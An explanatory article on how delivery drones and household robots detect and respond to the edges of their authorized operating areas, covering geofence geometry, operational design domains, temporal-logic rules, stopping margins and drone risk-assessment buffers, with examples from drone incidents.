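# How robots and drones should behave at the edge of their authorized operating area

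## What does it mean for a robot or drone to reach the edge of its operating area?

Delivery drones, sidewalk robots and household robots are embodied assistants, machines that act with some autonomy to carry out physical tasks for people. Each has an operating area, meaning the places, heights and times in which someone has authorized it to work. Aviation authorities, cities, manufacturers, operating companies and the people whose homes the machines enter each set part of that area. A machine reaches the edge when continuing its task would take it outside the area, either because it has come to a line on a map or because the conditions around it have changed.

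Suppose a drone carries medicine from a pharmacy to the back yard of a house, where a household robot picks it up and takes it upstairs to a patient. The drone's most direct route passes over a stadium, where the aviation authority has closed the airspace for an evening match. The yard is so narrow that a gust could push the drone over the neighbor's property. While the robot is outside, the rain becomes heavier than the robot's makers designed it to handle. Upstairs, the shortest way to the patient is through a study that the owner has told the robot not to enter.

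Software can represent the edge of the airspace over the stadium as a geofence, a boundary in coordinates that it checks against the machine's estimated position. That airspace is a keep-out zone, which the machine may not enter, while the yard is a keep-in zone, which it may not leave during the last part of the descent. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) calls geofences that combine the two "dual". It also distinguishes static fences, which come from a database of places such as airports, from dynamic ones, which software generates in flight around unforeseen obstacles.

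A breach occurs when either the machine or its estimated position crosses a boundary. One can cross without the other. For example, a drone whose satellite fix is off by five meters can hover over the neighbor's property while its software places it inside the owner's yard.

A geofence is poorly suited to the rain and the study. Nobody can store the coordinates of a downpour in advance. The study does have coordinates, but it is closed because someone wants it closed, and that may change within hours.

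### What a machine may do and what it can do

The stadium, the fence and the study are limits of permission. The drone could fly over the stadium and the robot could roll into the study, but someone with the authority to forbid it has done so. Rain limits the robot's capability, because its wheels may slip and its cameras may blur even on a lawn where it is allowed to be.

A drone can have permission to fly somewhere without being able to fly there safely. On October 1, 2025, near Tolleson, Arizona, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same construction crane while on commercial flights under an exemption from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), a copy of a record from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened. Amazon's ground crews scan the surroundings from rooftops twice a day. That morning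 they scanned at about 6:58 and found nothing in the way. The crane had been at the site since 5:30, but its crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00, after the scan. The planned route ran about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet. It was daylight, with ten miles of visibility. The drones were allowed to be there, but they evidently could not detect the crane or could not avoid it.

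The opposite case, in which a drone is able to make a flight but not permitted to, is common in the same industry. Wing and Zipline, which deliver for Walmart, have together completed more than two million deliveries worldwide, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Yet the United States still has no general rule for drone flights beyond a pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the final version remained under federal review. Operators meanwhile rely on individual permissions such as Amazon's exemption. A rival with an identical drone but no such permission would have to keep it within its pilot's sight, even though it could fly just as far.

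Permission can also cover one act but not another at the same spot. When a city or a tribal government posts a "No Drone Zone" sign, it bars drones from taking off or landing there but not from flying overhead, because only the FAA can restrict airspace. Conversely, FAA's *No Drone Zone* states that "airspace authorization does not mean land use approval." It is less clear how high a private landowner's control extends. FAA's *State Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Fact Sheet* mentions a law that would have made it trespass to fly below 350 feet over someone's land without consent, and lists it among measures that raise preemption issues, meaning they may conflict with federal law. So it would be much harder to defend the pharmacy's drone landing on the neighbor's lawn than drifting over the fence at sixty feet.

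Limits on permission and capability need different remedies. The owner can let a robot into the study by saying "go ahead," but consent doesn't make the lawn less slippery. Capability limits also tend to be gradual, unlike a closed door. Outside the conditions engineers planned for, performance may drop "without necessarily leading to a safety issue," according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026).

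A machine needs both permission to act and the ability to do so safely. Let P(t) be the set of situations in which its authorities allow it to work at time t, and C(t) the set in which it can work safely. It should act only in the overlap, P(t) ∩ C(t), whose boundary is the edge that matters. P changes when a person or an agency revises it, while C changes with gusts, dirt on a lens and battery charge, sometimes within a minute.

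*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends building a similar separation into the machine. A learned model proposes an action, and another part of the system checks permissions and current conditions before anything moves. The check can allow, restrict or deny the action, or escalate it to a person.

### Terms that come from driverless cars

The capability side is usually called the operational design domain (ODD), the full set of conditions, such as place, weather, light and speed, in which engineers designed a system to work. The term comes from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation that SAE International, a vehicle engineering standards body, first issued in January 2014. A revision, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), covers only motor vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces the ODD definition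 from a later edition, which includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* gives two reasons for a system to have such limits. The sensors may not provide a good enough picture, as when low sun shines into a camera, or the vehicle may not be able to act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. Both problems affect the robot on the wet lawn.

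Other fields have since borrowed the idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). For ships, Rødseth and colleagues proposed an "operational envelope". As *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes it, the envelope also includes the capabilities of the human operators and the available fallbacks, so the limits depend partly on who is on watch.

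No list of conditions is complete, so there has to be a rule for conditions the list omits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the concept to farm machines, describes a format called OpenODD with two modes. The restrictive mode treats unlisted conditions as outside the domain, while the permissive mode treats them as inside. If the household robot's list mentions rain and snow but not hail, a hailstorm is outside the robot's domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode.

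J3016 also defines terms for what happens next. A fallback is what the machine does when it cannot continue its task or is not allowed to. The minimal risk condition is the stable state with the least risk available, usually a stop, that a fallback is meant to reach. For cars, SAE International names two triggers for fallback: a failure that affects the driving, and exit from the ODD. An owner's change of mind doesn't fit either trigger very well. The same entry cautions that a system able to perform the task is not necessarily able to perform the fallback, and this applies to any machine. For example, a robot that has crossed a lawn many times in dry weather may have no good way to get off it when the grass is wet.

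"Minimal risk" is hard to define. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, requires a "stable, stopped condition." BSI's original wording, from January 2020, asked only for a state that minimizes the likelihood of a collision. BSI's examples range from a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder with a minor sensor fault to a slow shuttle that stops where it is when its laser scanner breaks.

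A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) splits the term "minimal risk condition" in two, which helps settle whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts. The attainable condition is the best state the automated system can reach with whatever faults it has. The expected condition is the one a working system should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, and the car stops in its lane because the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping there may be the best the damaged system can do, but the expected condition was the shoulder, so the system has failed. Without a distinction like this, the definition is circular, because every machine attains its minimal risk condition by doing whatever it is able to do. The circularity is a bigger problem for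 drones, because they all come to a stop eventually.

### A drone cannot park, and a study is not an airport

A drone falls if it cuts its motors and drains its battery if it hovers. Amazon's MK30, the model involved in the Tolleson collisions, therefore makes what the company calls a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic. According to FLYING, it switches from forward to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot.

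That assumes the drone can still fly properly. On November 20, 2026, in the Detroit suburb of Huntington Woods, an Amazon drone hit a fiber-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It came to a stable stop, but on the roof of a neighbor's garage or shed, tangled in power lines. The utility briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that federal regulators had opened an investigation.

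European drone law sets more than one boundary around a flight. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the operator plans normal flight inside a "flight geography." A contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and the operator's contingency procedures apply there. Together, the two form the operational volume. A buffer on the ground around the operational volume is meant to protect people below if the drone leaves it. A drone can therefore leave its flight geography and still be inside the contingency volume.

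A sidewalk robot can stop, but it then stands in someone's way. It can also obstruct people while inside its mapped boundaries. At the end of August 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk. The company told reporters that an error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

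Inside a home, the limits are mostly social, and no agency maps them. An owner closes a room because someone is asleep or there are private papers on the desk, and conveys this by saying so or shutting the door. An ODD can include some limits of this kind. One list of factors that Hawkins passes on includes social norms alongside terrain and weather. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that a label like "indoor operation" is too broad to be useful, and that a robot's boundary should also cover its tools, its payloads, how close people may be and what kinds of contact it may make. Stopping is not automatically safe here either, because a robot that freezes while supporting a person or holding something hazardous may cause an injury.

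### Five links between a limit and a response

Every response at a boundary depends on a chain of five elements: a stated limit, an estimate of position and conditions, a decision, an action and a report to someone. *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing systems for certification, gives an example that includes all five. The limit is a maximum altitude. Software compares the drone's estimated altitude with this limit and starts a recovery if wind has carried the drone above it, or so close to it that a navigation error could put the drone over. That safety distance is the margin, the distance or time before a boundary at which the machine must begin to react. The drone then tries to drop back to a target altitude within five seconds. If it succeeds, it continues the mission. If not, it lands, sends its landing location to the ground station and ends the mission. The listed response includes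 a report only when the recovery fails, so a drone could stray and recover repeatedly without its operator finding out.

People can perform some of the steps between detecting a boundary and responding to it. The European regulation defines "geo-awareness" as a function that detects a potential breach and alerts the remote pilot, who then has to prevent it. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), the European standard for meeting the geo-awareness requirements, makes geofencing that acts on the flight a separate, optional function. If the pilot has stepped away, a drone with geo-awareness alone has nothing on board to choose a response or carry it out.

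Each link can fail in its own way:

- The stated limit can be wrong, missing or out of date.
- The estimate can put the machine in the wrong place, or miss a change in the weather or in its own condition.
- The decision can come too late, or select a response that suits some other machine or moment.
- The action can fall short because a motor, a brake or the wind does not allow it.
- The report can get lost, or reach someone who has no power to act on it.

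A failed altitude estimate brought down an Amazon MK30 drone at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024, one of two MK30 crashes there that month during tests of a software update. The probable cause, according to the record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was an improper altitude indication from the update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Bloomberg attributed the crashes to rain on the sensors, but FLYING noted that the NTSB found there had been no rain in the area that day. Neither a limit on flying in rain nor a perfectly drawn geofence would have prevented the crash.

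At Tolleson, the stated limit had failed by eight in the morning, when the crane went up inside airspace the crews had marked as clear. The drone in NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) struck the crane at about 9:49. The next drone left the delivery center at 9:56 and hit the same crane two minutes later, while the crane's operator was still looking into the first strike. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two such crashes within minutes "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists." The second collision looks like a failure to report. Seven minutes was long enough to hold the second drone on its pad, if news of the first collision had reached a person or program that could cancel the departure.

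## How is a boundary written so that a machine can check it?

A machine can check a boundary only if it is written in quantities the machine can measure, which for places are coordinates. The simplest fence is a cylinder. PX4's *Geofence*, part of the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, describes one with its base centered on the drone's home position, a maximum radius r and a maximum altitude h. If home is at (0, 0), a drone at (x, y) and altitude z is inside when x² + y² ≤ r² and z ≤ h.

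A cylinder is good enough for keeping a drone within radio range, but over a narrow yard its circular outline either cuts off the corners or takes in part of the neighbor's lawn. A polygon fits better. The operator lists its corners in order, and software joins each corner to the next with a straight edge. *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, from the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, gives a limit of 70 corners per polygon.

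Software can also draw the fence from map data. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* does this with alpha shapes. An alpha shape is the outline made by rolling a disk around a set of points and joining each pair of points that the disk touches at the same time. A small disk reaches into courtyards, while a very large one traces only the outer hull. The method computed 1,309 fences in a test area in southeast England, and they fitted buildings and grounds more tightly than automatically drawn polygons did. People had to judge the fit by hand, and each run took one or two seconds longer.

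### Counting the crossings

Ray casting is a common way to check whether a point lies inside a polygon. The software extends a ray from the point in any direction and counts the edges it crosses. Each crossing switches between inside and outside, and the far end of the ray is outside, so the point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

Suppose the patient's yard wraps around a greenhouse on three sides and has a slanting east fence. In meters, its corners are (0, 0), (12, 0), (14, 8), (8, 8), (8, 3), (4, 3), (4, 8) and (0, 8). The drone hovers at (2, 5), and the ray runs due east along the line y = 5. An edge from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) that spans this line meets it at

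x = x₁ + (5 − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁).

The ray crosses the greenhouse walls at x = 4 and x = 8, and the slanting fence at x = 12 + 5 × 2/8 = 13.25. The west fence, at x = 0, is behind the drone and doesn't count. That makes three crossings, so the drone is inside the yard. From (6, 5), above the greenhouse, the ray crosses only at 8 and 13.25, so that point is outside. From (13.5, 5) it crosses nothing, because the drone is 25 centimeters past the fence.

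The count can be wrong when the ray hits a corner. From (2, 3), the eastward ray runs along the south wall of the greenhouse. A program that counts every edge the ray touches gets four: the south wall, the two walls that end there, and the slanting fence. Four is an even number, so the program wrongly places the drone outside. A common remedy is to count an edge only if one end lies strictly above the ray's line and the other lies on or below it. This excludes the south wall and reduces the count to three. Galetzka and Glauner (2012) call the check "error-prone" because of such special cases, and prove an algorithm correct for all points and polygons, including polygons whose edges cross each other.

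If a polygon's edges cross, two methods of checking whether a point is inside can give different results. When a fence is a five-pointed star drawn in one continuous line, a ray from the center crosses two edges, an even number, so the ray method counts the center as outside. Another method computes the winding number, which is how many times the perimeter travels around the point, and counts the point as outside only if that number is zero. The winding number at the star's center is two, so this method counts the center as inside. MAVLink, a message format that drones and ground stations use to exchange commands, avoids the ambiguity by forbidding fence polygons that intersect themselves.

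A boundary also needs a rule for whether a point exactly on the line counts as inside or outside. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robot software, includes a polygon test that counts borders as outside, according to ROS's *Function polygon_utils::isInside*. This is cautious for a keep-in zone but lenient for a keep-out zone, where a robot on the line passes the check.

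### Rounding and the shape of the earth

Computers store coordinates with a limited number of digits, and a tiny rounding error can make a program take the wrong branch. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues studied this problem in a NASA geofencing library that uses winding numbers, in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*. In one of their examples, a polygon has an edge from (1, 1) to (3, 2), and the point being checked is roughly (2.0000000000000002, 1.5). The point is outside the polygon, but ordinary computer arithmetic puts it inside.

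No satellite receiver could resolve that difference, so this example alone matters little. A more troubling problem is that the calculated contribution of a single edge can be wrong even when the point is far from that edge. Such errors are conjectured to cancel over the whole polygon, but the researchers knew of no proof. Their rewritten program returns a warning whenever rounding might have changed its execution path. The fence check can therefore return "inside", "outside" or a warning, and a designer has to decide beforehand what the drone should do after a warning.

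The corners of a fence are usually given as latitudes and longitudes, and a "straight" edge between them can be drawn in more than one way on a round earth. Neeley and Narkawicz (2017), in *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, measured how far apart these possible edges are. Two NASA geofencing systems project the corners onto a flat plane that touches the earth near the fence. If both ends of an edge are within one nautical mile of the point of contact, the projected edge is at most 0.1 millimeters from the great circle, the shortest path on a sphere.

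A simpler projection treats latitude and longitude as a flat grid, and its error grows away from the equator. For an east-west edge of length L at latitude φ, the error at the midpoint is about L² tan φ / 8R, where R is the earth's radius. At 45 degrees, this is two centimeters for a one-kilometer edge and two meters for a ten-kilometer edge. The choice of projection hardly matters for a yard, but along a delivery corridor it could determine which side of a property line the drone is on.

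A height limit must also specify where the measurement starts. ArduPilot's *Fences* lists four references: sea level, the home position, the origin of the drone's own position estimate, and the terrain below. Suppose the pharmacy is the home position, 100 meters above sea level, and the patient's house is on a hill at 140 meters. A ceiling of 60 meters above home, the default reference, lets the drone fly only 20 meters above the house. If the ceiling is measured from the terrain instead, the drone can fly 60 meters above the house. If the drone cannot determine its altitude relative to the chosen reference during flight, ArduPilot treats the fence as breached.

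ArduPilot's altitude limits apply everywhere, and its polygons define only horizontal boundaries, so an operator cannot use them to set a lower ceiling over one street than over the next.

### One drawing, two permissions

Operators often draw several zones. The machine must stay out of every keep-out zone, but a set of keep-in zones is ambiguous, because the machine may have to be inside all of them at once or inside at least one.

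According to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*, when keep-in zones overlap, crossing the boundary of one is by default a breach even if the vehicle is still inside another. The operator can change a setting to merge the zones into one.

Suppose two rectangles, A and B, are each 400 meters deep. A runs from x = 0 to x = 600 meters and B from x = 400 to x = 1,000 meters, so they overlap in a strip 200 meters wide.

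| Drone's position (m) | In A? | In B? | Default rule: must be in both | Merged zones: either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 200) | yes | no | breach | allowed |
| (500, 200) | yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| (800, 200) | no | yes | breach | allowed |
| (1100, 200) | no | no | breach | breach |

The default rule permits flight over 8 hectares, while merging the zones permits it over 40. An operator who drew B to extend A, as most people would assume from the picture, has instead shrunk the permitted area from 24 hectares to 8. If a pilot forgets to delete yesterday's fence and draws a new one ten kilometers away, no point lies inside both, so the drone is in breach wherever it goes.

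The manual makes the mistake easier. *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* describes a plane that could fly in the union of two overlapping fences, but later restricts the vehicle to "the complete overlap area of all of the inclusion fences." The newer *Fences* page lists the merging option as bit 2 of a setting in one place and bit 1 in another, apparently because the first passage counts bits from one and the second from zero. Counting from one, bit 1 prevents changes of flight mode after a breach.

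PX4 interprets the same drawing the opposite way. Its source file *geofence.h* (Cyr and Gubler, 2013) documents the check as a logical formula. A position passes if it is inside at least one keep-in polygon, outside every keep-out polygon, and between the minimum and maximum altitudes. It also passes this check if nobody has configured a polygon, which resembles OpenODD's permissive mode, where anything unlisted is allowed. According to PX4's manual, the autopilot also rejects any fence that leaves out the home position, which would catch a forgotten fence from another site.

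So two drones could store the same coordinates but be allowed to fly in different areas. The cleanest fix is to store the combining rule with the shapes. MAVLink has a field for this, called the "inclusion group." The drone must be inside every zone of at least one group. If rectangles A and B have the same group number, the drone must stay where they overlap. If they have different numbers, it may fly anywhere in either rectangle. This works only if the autopilot's software reads the field.

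### Forbidden cells on a floor plan

Indoor robots usually navigate on a grid, so a keep-out zone can be a set of cells. Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, has a keepout filter that reads these cells from an image. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* describes how a user makes this image by copying the robot's map, painting the closed areas black in an image editor and saving the result as a mask. Software then converts each pixel into a number from 0 to 100. A cell with the value 100 is forbidden, a cell with the value 0 is free, and the robot may enter cells with values from 1 to 99 but should prefer to avoid them. The software checks a position by looking up one cell, however irregular the zone's outline.

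The graded values can encode rules that a polygon cannot, such as "use the hallway past the nursery only if the other way is blocked." But the default conversion mode turns a mid-gray pixel into "unknown" instead of "undesirable," so the user has to select another mode to keep the gradation.

Inverting the mask's colors turns it into a keep-in zone. The user marks the permitted lanes as free and everything else as forbidden, which suits a warehouse where robots should stay on marked routes.

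The mask's effect also depends on which part of the software uses it. Nav2 keeps a global cost map for planning routes and a local one for steering through the immediate surroundings. If only the global map has the filter, the robot plans a route around the study, but the local map does not stop it from clipping the corner of the room. If only the local map has the filter, the robot will not enter the study, but its planned path may still lead through it. Nav2 recommends enabling the filter in both maps, with exceptions for cases such as an operator who might accept the robot briefly clipping a corner.

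The check also has to account for the robot's width. According to Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters*, some planners first check only the cost at the robot's center. Unless the user adds a layer that inflates the zone, a robot 60 centimeters wide could extend 30 centimeters into the study while its center stayed in the hall.

The same page describes an override for a robot that is already in a forbidden zone, perhaps because the owner closed the room while it was inside. All the cells around the robot are now forbidden, so a planner may find no permitted way out. The override changes those cells from forbidden to heavily penalized, which lets the robot leave and pushes it to do so quickly. The override is off by default.

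*Nav2 virtual layer plugin*, an announcement on a robotics forum, describes an add-on that lets users redraw zones while the robot is running by inserting circles, lines and polygons into the cost map. Where shapes overlap, the plugin uses the highest cost. This is the cautious choice, because drawing another shape can close a cell but never open one.

### Conditions, tasks and hours

Rain, darkness and crowding have no outline, so an ODD has to state them as values. Two standards for automated road vehicles, BSI's PAS 1883 and the international ISO 34503, supply a taxonomy. Both sort conditions into scenery, such as the type of road; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. An engineer who adapted this to the household robot might write:

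surface is paving or short grass, AND rain ≤ 2 mm per hour, AND light ≥ 50 lux, AND speed ≤ 1 m/s.

Each term is as easy to compute as the radius of a cylinder if the robot can measure the quantity. A robot without a rain sensor needs a weather feed or a way to infer rain from its camera images. A robot also can't check for "heavy rain" until someone defines it with a number, which is one reason vague wording causes trouble later.

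A robot's permission to enter an area can depend on what it is carrying, why it was sent, and the time of day. Road taxonomies do not naturally cover the first two. For example, a patient's family might allow a robot into the bedroom to deliver medicine, with a payload under one kilogram, between 8:00 and 21:00. That permission would not cover the same robot arriving at 22:00, or at noon with a vacuum cleaner.

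Parts of this already exist in drone software. The geofencing database in *A New Approach* can store permitted hours and limits on noise and video recording along with the coordinates. MAVLink has a command that a drone, or a ground station on its behalf, can use to request authorization to arm, meaning to make its motors ready to run. An approval includes how many seconds it is valid for, and a refusal includes a reason. However, the command has no field for what a drone already in the air should do when that time runs out.

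For ground robots, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, propose a fuller format. An "embodied capability module" is a piece of robot software for one skill, such as grasping, and its contract is a machine-readable description of what it needs and does. One of the contract's six parts covers permissions:

- Physical permissions cover the zones the robot may enter, how close it may come to people and how much force it may use.
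- Data permissions cover sensor streams, maps, databases of objects and information about users.
- Network permissions cover cloud services and other outside connections.
- Operational permissions cover irreversible actions, high-force operations and safety-critical maneuvers.
- Audit requirements state what the robot must log and what someone must review.

Software compares these requests with the robot's policy before installation. A module passes only if the policy allows every permission it requests and its dependencies, hardware needs and other required fields also meet the requirements. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that brings a medical instrument to a clinician. The handover module needs permission to work within half a meter of a person, but the policy allows only driving in corridors. An ordinary compatibility check would accept the combination because the modules'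 data formats match. The contract check would detect the missing permission before the robot reached the clinician.

Another check, using the robot's current state, runs each time other software calls the module. This matters for the study, which may have been open at installation but closed an hour ago. Catching a permission withdrawn after the call would still require another mechanism. The list also has no field for hours or payloads, so it would need an extension to include the family's rule about medicine.

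Qin and colleagues tested the contracts on documented failures in ROS systems. Their checker predicted 10 of 32 failures (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another, while the best simpler checks predicted at most 19%. Neither collection contained a documented failure caused by permissions, so the results support other parts of the contract, mainly those on shared hardware and changed interfaces. The researchers call the permission part "forward-looking."

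### Rules that extend over time

All the checks so far concern a single moment, but temporal logic can state rules about a whole trip. *T^3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses Signal Temporal Logic to verify robot routes. In this logic, G means "at every time," F means "at some time" and U means "until." The expression in(A) is true while the robot is in region A. A subscript such as [0,10] limits an operator to the next ten seconds.

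The first rule is "never enter zone K":

G ¬in(K)

In plain words, at every time, the robot is not in K. The second is "if outside zone A, be back inside within 10 seconds":

G (¬in(A) → F<sub>[0,10]</sub> in(A))

At every time, if the robot is outside A, then at some time in the next ten seconds it is inside A.

Once the robot enters K, the first formula is false for the entire trip, whether the robot leaves at once or parks there for the night. The second formula's "if" clause describes a breach, and its "then" clause sets a duty with a deadline. A drone that a gust pushes out of A at second 20 satisfies the rule if it returns at second 26 and violates it if it returns at second 33. Logicians call a duty that arises from a breach a contrary-to-duty obligation. The five-second altitude recovery in *DesCert* has the same form.

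A numerical version of the logic shows the difference too. Li and Zhao compute a robustness score, which is negative when a route violates the formula. For "never enter K," a natural score is the robot's smallest distance from K over the trip, with distances inside K counted as negative. If four successive readings are 5, 2, −1 and 3 meters, the score is −1, and it stays at −1 however far away the robot drives afterward. Going deeper into K would lower the score, but leaving never raises it, so a planner that used only this score would have no incentive to leave.

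The second formula has its own gaps. It doesn't prohibit leaving A, so a designer who wants the robot to stay in has to add that as a separate rule and say what applies once the robot has broken it. It also asks for only one moment inside. A drone could hover over the neighbor's lawn all afternoon and satisfy the formula by dipping back across the fence every nine seconds. A stricter version closes the loophole:

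G (¬in(A) → F<sub>[0,10]</sub> G<sub>[0,60]</sub> in(A))

Now the drone must begin a stay of at least a minute within ten seconds of any moment outside.

Software checks such formulas on a series of sampled positions. At 15 meters per second with one sample per second, a drone could cross a ten-meter keep-out zone between two samples and still pass the check. Li and Zhao note that frequent sampling makes such errors negligible. In their system, a language model turns a person's instructions into a route, and they use the check mainly to reject bad plans before the robot moves. Someone still has to get the formula right, and translating an owner's words into a formula is a separate problem.

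## How early must the machine notice the edge and react?

A machine's margin must cover the distance it travels while it reacts and stops, plus any error in its estimated position. The margin depends mostly on speed for a fast drone, and mostly on position error for a sidewalk robot.

### Reaction, braking and error

Let v be the machine's speed toward the boundary, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. During the reaction time the machine continues at full speed and covers vt. It then slows steadily to zero, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v/2 × v/a = v²/2a. Adding allowances for errors in the position estimate and in the map gives

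margin = vt + v²/2a + position error + map error.

A delivery drone might fly at 15 m/s, react in one second and brake at 3 m/s², gently enough for a parcel of medicine. It would cover 15 meters before it started to brake and 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 meters while braking, so it would need 52.5 meters to stop, plus a margin for error. Halving the reaction time would save 7.5 meters, and doubling the deceleration would save 18.75. Halving the speed would save more than 35 meters, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

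The formula can also be turned around to give a speed limit that falls as the machine nears the edge. If d meters remain after the allowances, the machine can still stop in time as long as

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With ten meters left, the drone may fly at 5.3 m/s. With 2.5 meters left, it may fly at 1.9 m/s.

A sidewalk robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 meters to stop. Doubling the deceleration would save less than 40 centimeters. But a satellite position error of three meters adds three meters to the margin, which is more than the width of many sidewalks. On a sidewalk that narrow, a fence based on satellite position alone would make the robot react wherever it drove. The robot needs another way to locate the curb, such as a camera or a laser scanner, and spending on that will reduce the margin more than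 spending on better brakes.

### The space around a planned flight

Drone regulators use a version of this calculation to decide how much room a flight needs. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, publishes a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5, set out in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), shares the flight geography, contingency volume and ground buffer with European drone law, adds an adjacent area beyond them, and sets further rules for each:

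- **Flight geography.** It must include every point where the drone will hover.
- **Contingency volume.** Entering it is always an abnormal situation, even if nothing has gone wrong with the drone. The crew must return the drone to the flight geography.
- **Ground risk buffer.** A drone that leaves the contingency volume counts as out of control, a state whose outcome "highly relies on providence." The crew starts emergency procedures, such as cutting the power, and the drone should come down inside this strip.
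- **Adjacent area.** The drone may crash here if the emergency procedures fail too and it flies away. The area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at maximum speed, but at least 5 and at most 35 kilometers.

At 15 m/s the drone would cover 2.7 kilometers in three minutes, so the five-kilometer minimum applies. The operator estimates the average population density there and checks for large outdoor crowds, such as the one at the stadium, within one kilometer of the operational volume. These two findings determine how robust the drone's containment has to be.

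The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted SORA 2.5 in 2025. Annex A of its version, in EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), gives sample formulas for sizing these areas. The width of the contingency volume is the sum of a satellite error, a position-holding error (how far the drone drifts from the point it is trying to hold), a map error, the reaction distance and the distance needed for the contingency maneuver. For a multirotor drone that stops and hovers, the maneuver takes

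½ V₀² / (g tan Θ),

where V₀ is the maximum operating speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and Θ is the angle to which the drone can tilt. A multirotor brakes by leaning back. If it holds its height while leaning, its deceleration is g tan Θ, so this is v²/2a again.

EASA's examples use a tilt of 45 degrees, which gives a deceleration of 9.81 m/s². The drone above, braking at 3 m/s², tilts only about 17 degrees. The two assumptions lead to quite different widths at 15 m/s:

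| Part of the width (m) | 17° tilt | 45° tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite error | 3 | 3 |
| Position-holding error | 3 | 3 |
| Map error | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction distance, 1 s | 15 | 15 |
| Stopping distance | 37.5 | 11.5 |
| Contingency volume | 59.5 | 33.5 |

An operator who copied the 45-degree figure from the example for this gentler drone would draw the contingency volume 26 meters too narrow.

The one-second reaction time that EASA assumes for a pilot who starts the maneuver by hand also looks optimistic. *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), uses the same second in its version of the formula, written for the older SORA 2.0, but gives five seconds as the typical reaction time for a remote pilot avoiding other aircraft. Responding to a fence alarm is easier than judging another aircraft's path, so the right figure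 for a fence may lie between the two. At five seconds, the drone would travel 75 meters before it began to brake, and its contingency volume would have to be 119.5 meters wide. Both regulators accept a shorter reaction time for automatic geofences. FOCA also offers a rule of thumb of ten seconds at cruise speed, which would give this drone 150 meters, enough even for a pilot who takes five seconds to react.

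The width formula leaves out wind. The speed that matters at a boundary is ground speed, and a drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air with a 5 m/s tailwind has a ground speed of 20 m/s. Its margin before allowances is then 86.7 meters instead of 52.5. An operator could account for this by entering the higher speed as V₀.

The default errors are too large for small places. They add up to seven meters, but the patient's yard is only eight meters deep, so no point in it is more than four meters from a boundary. A drone with those errors would have to react even while hovering in the middle. EASA lets operators use better values if they have evidence, and one of its examples uses a satellite error of 0.5 meters. If good equipment and a surveyed fence line reduced the total error to 1.5 meters, at most 2.5 meters would remain, and the drone could move at up to 1.9 m/s.

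SORA itself allows a contingency volume to extend over the neighbor's lawn. It covers fatal injuries to people outside the operation and excludes privacy, so it requires the operator to count the neighbors as people at risk but not to ask their permission.

### Where the drone comes down

The ground risk buffer depends on height, because a drone that loses power keeps moving forward as it falls. If the flight geography reaches 60 meters above the ground, EASA adds 1 meter for barometric error, 10.5 meters for a one-second climb at 45 degrees before the pilot reacts, and 11.5 meters for the height gained if all the drone's speed turns into climb. The contingency volume therefore reaches 83 meters.

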